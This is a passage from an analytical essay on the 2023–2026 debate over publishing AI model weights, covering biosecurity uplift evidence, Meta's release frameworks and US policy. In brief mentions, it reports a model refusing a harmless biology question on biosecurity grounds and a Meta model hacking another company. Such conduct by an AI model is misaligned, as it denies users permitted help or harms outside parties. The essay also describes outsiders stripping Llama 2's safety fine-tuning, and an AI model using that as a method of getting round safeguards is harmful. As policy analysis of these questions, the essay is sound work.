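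The gap has probably narrowed since then. For *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist graded several models' answers to a question about a method used in medical diagnosis. Two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, got 85 per cent, Claude Opus 5 got 75, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one harmless question and one grader. But if today's downloadable models are at least as good as the hosted models of mid-2025, the results of Zhang and Hong apply to them too, and they give users a large advantage over online searching on written tasks but a small and uncertain one in the laboratory.

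Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) instead compares an open-weight model with similar open models, including gpt-oss and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. The model scored no higher than the others on biological and chemical tests, and Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the risk of a catastrophe. This is a reasonable conclusion about marginal risk, because an attacker could download one of the other models. But if every developer compares its model with the last few releases, each one can add almost nothing while the total help available beyond a search engine keeps growing. Measuring that total would take a trial comparing people who use an open-weight model with people who use the internet alone. Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions an uplift trial with novices but gives no results.

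## The argument over releasing model weights, from 2023 to 2026

Zuckerberg replied to Harris that an attacker could find such information elsewhere. His prepared remarks that day defended open release on other grounds and did not mention weapons. Critics have answered each of his arguments, though some answers are stronger than others.

### The case Zuckerberg brought to the forum

Zuckerberg began his case for openness with American leadership. He said that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi, and that he would rather American companies set the world's standard because they could work with their own government on important issues. But working with a company lets a government influence a model only before its release, and a company that publishes weights also gives them to foreign competitors, who save the cost of training. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*,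 Zuckerberg answered that closing models would not keep them from China either, since spies could steal them. The risk of theft is as much a reason for better security as for openness, because a theft can fail, and a successful one gives the model to one government instead of to everyone.

He also said that Meta could build safeguards into its models. Of those he listed, only the choice of training data still offers much protection once someone has downloaded a copy, because a downloader can't easily bring out knowledge that the model never learned. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models then resisted long attempts to teach them the subject and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it with a question.

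Zuckerberg based his security argument on ordinary software, saying that open-source programs are generally safer because more people can look for faults and share the repairs. A bank installs those repairs because a fault exposes it to attack. But if the fault is that a model will help with a weapon, an attacker who has a copy benefits from the fault and has no reason to update. Weights are also harder to inspect than program code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and see what a model will do. Outside scrutiny has still been useful. Harris's engineers and the participants in the MIT hackathon could alter and test Llama 2 only because Meta had published it. What outsiders learn from one model can improve the next, though it can't repair copies already taken.

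Lastly, he argued that open models level the playing field for people and businesses. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the point more sharply on social media in October 2023. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit them. If they succeeded, he warned, a few companies would control AI. He considered that the real catastrophe because people would come to depend on AI systems for most of their information.

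Only a few companies can afford to train leading models, though, so open release spreads the use of AI more than the power to make it. Those companies can also stop releasing them. When Meta kept a new model, Muse Spark, to itself in April 2026, *Life After Llama* reported concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. But they still had their copies. Blumenthal and Hawley complained that a released model can't be taken back, which also protects honest users if the company changes its mind.

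Zuckerberg ended by saying that Meta would reconsider if AI systems got close to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people. Altman had also left room that day for keeping some future models closed, so neither man defended publishing everything. But superintelligence is a poor threshold for weapons risks, because a model could give dangerous help in biology long before it surpassed people at everything else. Altman's case-by-case approach fits Harris's example better, provided that the developer tests the model with its safeguards removed. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in 2025.

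### Meta's conditions for release

In *Mark Zuckerberg* (2024), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put much the same objection to Zuckerberg as Harris had. Patel thought the models of the time were like a Google search, but he imagined one that could look at a failed experiment and explain what to change. He asked how Meta could prevent misuse of such a model if anyone could remove the fine-tuning. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and he agreed that some people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the protections.

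Zuckerberg said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else. He argued that if good AI were widespread, someone with a weaker AI would have less success hacking into a system protected by a stronger one. Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons didn't work that way. Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure everything did, and that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had AI able to understand and counter the threat. He suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training.

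This answer was more candid than the one witnesses remember from the forum. Zuckerberg also told Patel that he hadn't committed to releasing every model, and that the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel's objection applies here too if the model can be downloaded.

In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg turned his reported retort to Harris into a general test. Since models learn from information already on the internet, he wrote, people should start by asking whether a model can facilitate more harm than information anyone can quickly find through Google or another search engine. This is close to the definition of marginal risk, and it is a better test than whether a model will answer a dangerous question. Under this test, his reply about Llama 2 can't settle the matter for later models, because a model may fail even if its predecessor passed. Zuckerberg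 also wrote that openness suited Meta commercially because, unlike its rivals, it did not make its money by selling access to models.

Meta wrote a version of this test into its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophic attacks the framework listed, Meta would not release the model until it had reduced the risk. If a model would make such an attack possible and nothing else did, Meta would stop developing it. By the time Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again that April, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released strong open models. Zuckerberg talked about the values that models get from their makers and the security of code written by foreign models.

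By July 2025, Zuckerberg thought superintelligence was near enough to plan for. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", which was consistent with the reservation he had expressed at the forum. In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a clean break from Llama. Zuckerberg said that new open models would follow.

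Meta revised its rules at the same time. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff usually assess a model's dangers before adding safeguards, which is close to testing the model as Harris's engineers saw it, with its safeguards removed. Meta's own executives then decide whether to release the model based on the risk that remains with safeguards in place. This makes sense for a hosted model, but for an open one the result depends on whether they count safeguards that a downloader can remove. The framework requires evaluations to consider how Meta plans to deploy the model, and Meta must update its published risk report if it later opens a closed model.

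### Zuckerberg's 2026 essay

Zuckerberg set out his current view in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay signed "Mark" and dated 10 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, he published an opinion article with nearly the same title in the Wall Street Journal. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

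In 2023 Zuckerberg had treated the approach of superintelligence as a reason to reconsider openness. Now he expected it within a few years and wanted to distribute it widely, so that no company, government or AI system could dominate the rest. He argued that if only one person had an AI superhuman at hacking, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to repair their systems. He cited Hugging Face, which had recently used open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident.

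The argument is weaker for biology. A software company can release a fix within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. Zuckerberg partly acknowledged this by asking regulators to approve treatments faster. He also wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there was little money in it. That is evidence about motives, but it comes from a period when few people had the necessary skills, and AI might change that. He promised to adjust if harmful examples began to appear, which a company can do with a hosted model but not with weights it has already published.

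The hosts of the podcast This Week in Startups discussed one of the essay's proposals in *Meta's Vision for AI* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote that AI companies should keep reducing biological and chemical risks in their models, but that the government should first limit the production and distribution of harmful materials, because he expected physical things to be easier to control than knowledge. One host said he had never heard this idea, and his co-host replied that buyers already needed a licence for many hazardous chemicals. The idea had also appeared earlier in AI policy, in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which called for suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

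A company could distribute AI widely without publishing weights, by giving billions of people access to a hosted model. Meta promised only to resume releasing "some" open models. Zuckerberg also promised a fully private mode in which Meta could not see what people asked. In that mode, the hosted model could still refuse a request, but Meta would lose some of its ability to notice abuse.

He also announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. This partly answers Harris's complaint that Meta had decided for the whole world what was safe, since Zuckerberg would no longer decide alone. But the directors serve on the board of a company he controls, and people outside it would still have no vote.

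The podcast's first host thought openness was convenient for Meta as well. "When you're behind, you go open," he said. "When you're ahead, you go closed." Meta's releases that year fit this fairly well. Meta released Muse Glimmer with the essay, a 30-billion-parameter model that anyone could download under a permissive licence and run on a home computer, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). In September, Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 12 October it announced its most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) and offered them through its own paid services, again without saying whether it would release the weights.

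Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a much larger model than Glimmer. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta was giving away an older model after launching a stronger one. The delay may have a safety reason, since it gives testers more time with a model before an irreversible release. But Meta now sells access to its best models, which weakens the commercial argument Zuckerberg made in 2024.

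Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns, and that the model met its framework's thresholds for release, though it had yet to publish the full evaluation report. Harris's objection applies almost unchanged, because the model can run on two desktop computers, where Meta can't monitor it, and Meta encourages developers to train it further for their own purposes.

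### Harris since the forum

Harris has continued to warn about open models, but he has also come to emphasise the danger of concentrating control over AI. In November 2023 his podcast ran an episode on the promise and peril of open-source AI, with the researchers Elizabeth Seger and Jeffrey Ladish as guests. In a TED talk in April 2025, he said he expects chaos if developers release powerful AI to everyone without matching responsibility, including floods of fake media, more hacking and dangerous uses of biology. He also expects an extreme concentration of wealth and power if governments and a few companies keep the technology under their control.

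The second danger is the one LeCun and Zuckerberg warn about. Harris disagrees with them about the remedy because he doesn't think spreading AI widely will produce a stable balance. He called for a "narrow path" on which power comes with responsibility, and suggested measures such as product liability and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These would give companies reasons to be careful, but they wouldn't set a rule about which weights a company may publish. Liability would also be hard to apply to an open model that strangers had altered, since a court would have to decide how much of the harm was the original developer's fault.

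### What Washington did

The guests at the Senate's eighth forum included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, who has warned against releasing the weights of the most powerful models, and Andrew Ng, a prominent defender of open release. In their roadmap of May 2024, Schumer and his three colleagues asked Senate committees to investigate the implications of different kinds of release, from closed to fully open, but did not propose any limit on release.

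Biden's order had required the Commerce Department to study the question. In July 2024 one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report assessed marginal risk by comparing open models with closed ones and with existing technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but did not rule out future ones. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and prepare to act on them. This was reasonable when the few controlled studies had found no significant uplift. But since nobody can recall published weights, it would work only if the government noticed a dangerous ability before the release.

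President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, his administration said that the decision to release a model belonged to its developer and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued, much as Zuckerberg had at the forum, that such models could become global standards and should reflect American values. It also called for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. There is no evidence that the exchange between Harris and Zuckerberg influenced any of these decisions.

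BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lower barriers for open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. In an essay, he complained that American developers faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and he opposed limiting Americans' access to foreign open models.

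Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He estimated that the two releases had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

In September 2023, senators who wanted to keep the strongest downloadable models from the public could have focused on a few companies, above all Meta. Three years later, an attacker denied access to Meta's models could download a better one from China, so another American release adds less risk than it would have in 2023. Limiting the total risk from open models would require an agreement that included China. Screening orders for dangerous materials also requires suppliers in many countries to cooperate, but it can work whichever model the buyer has used.
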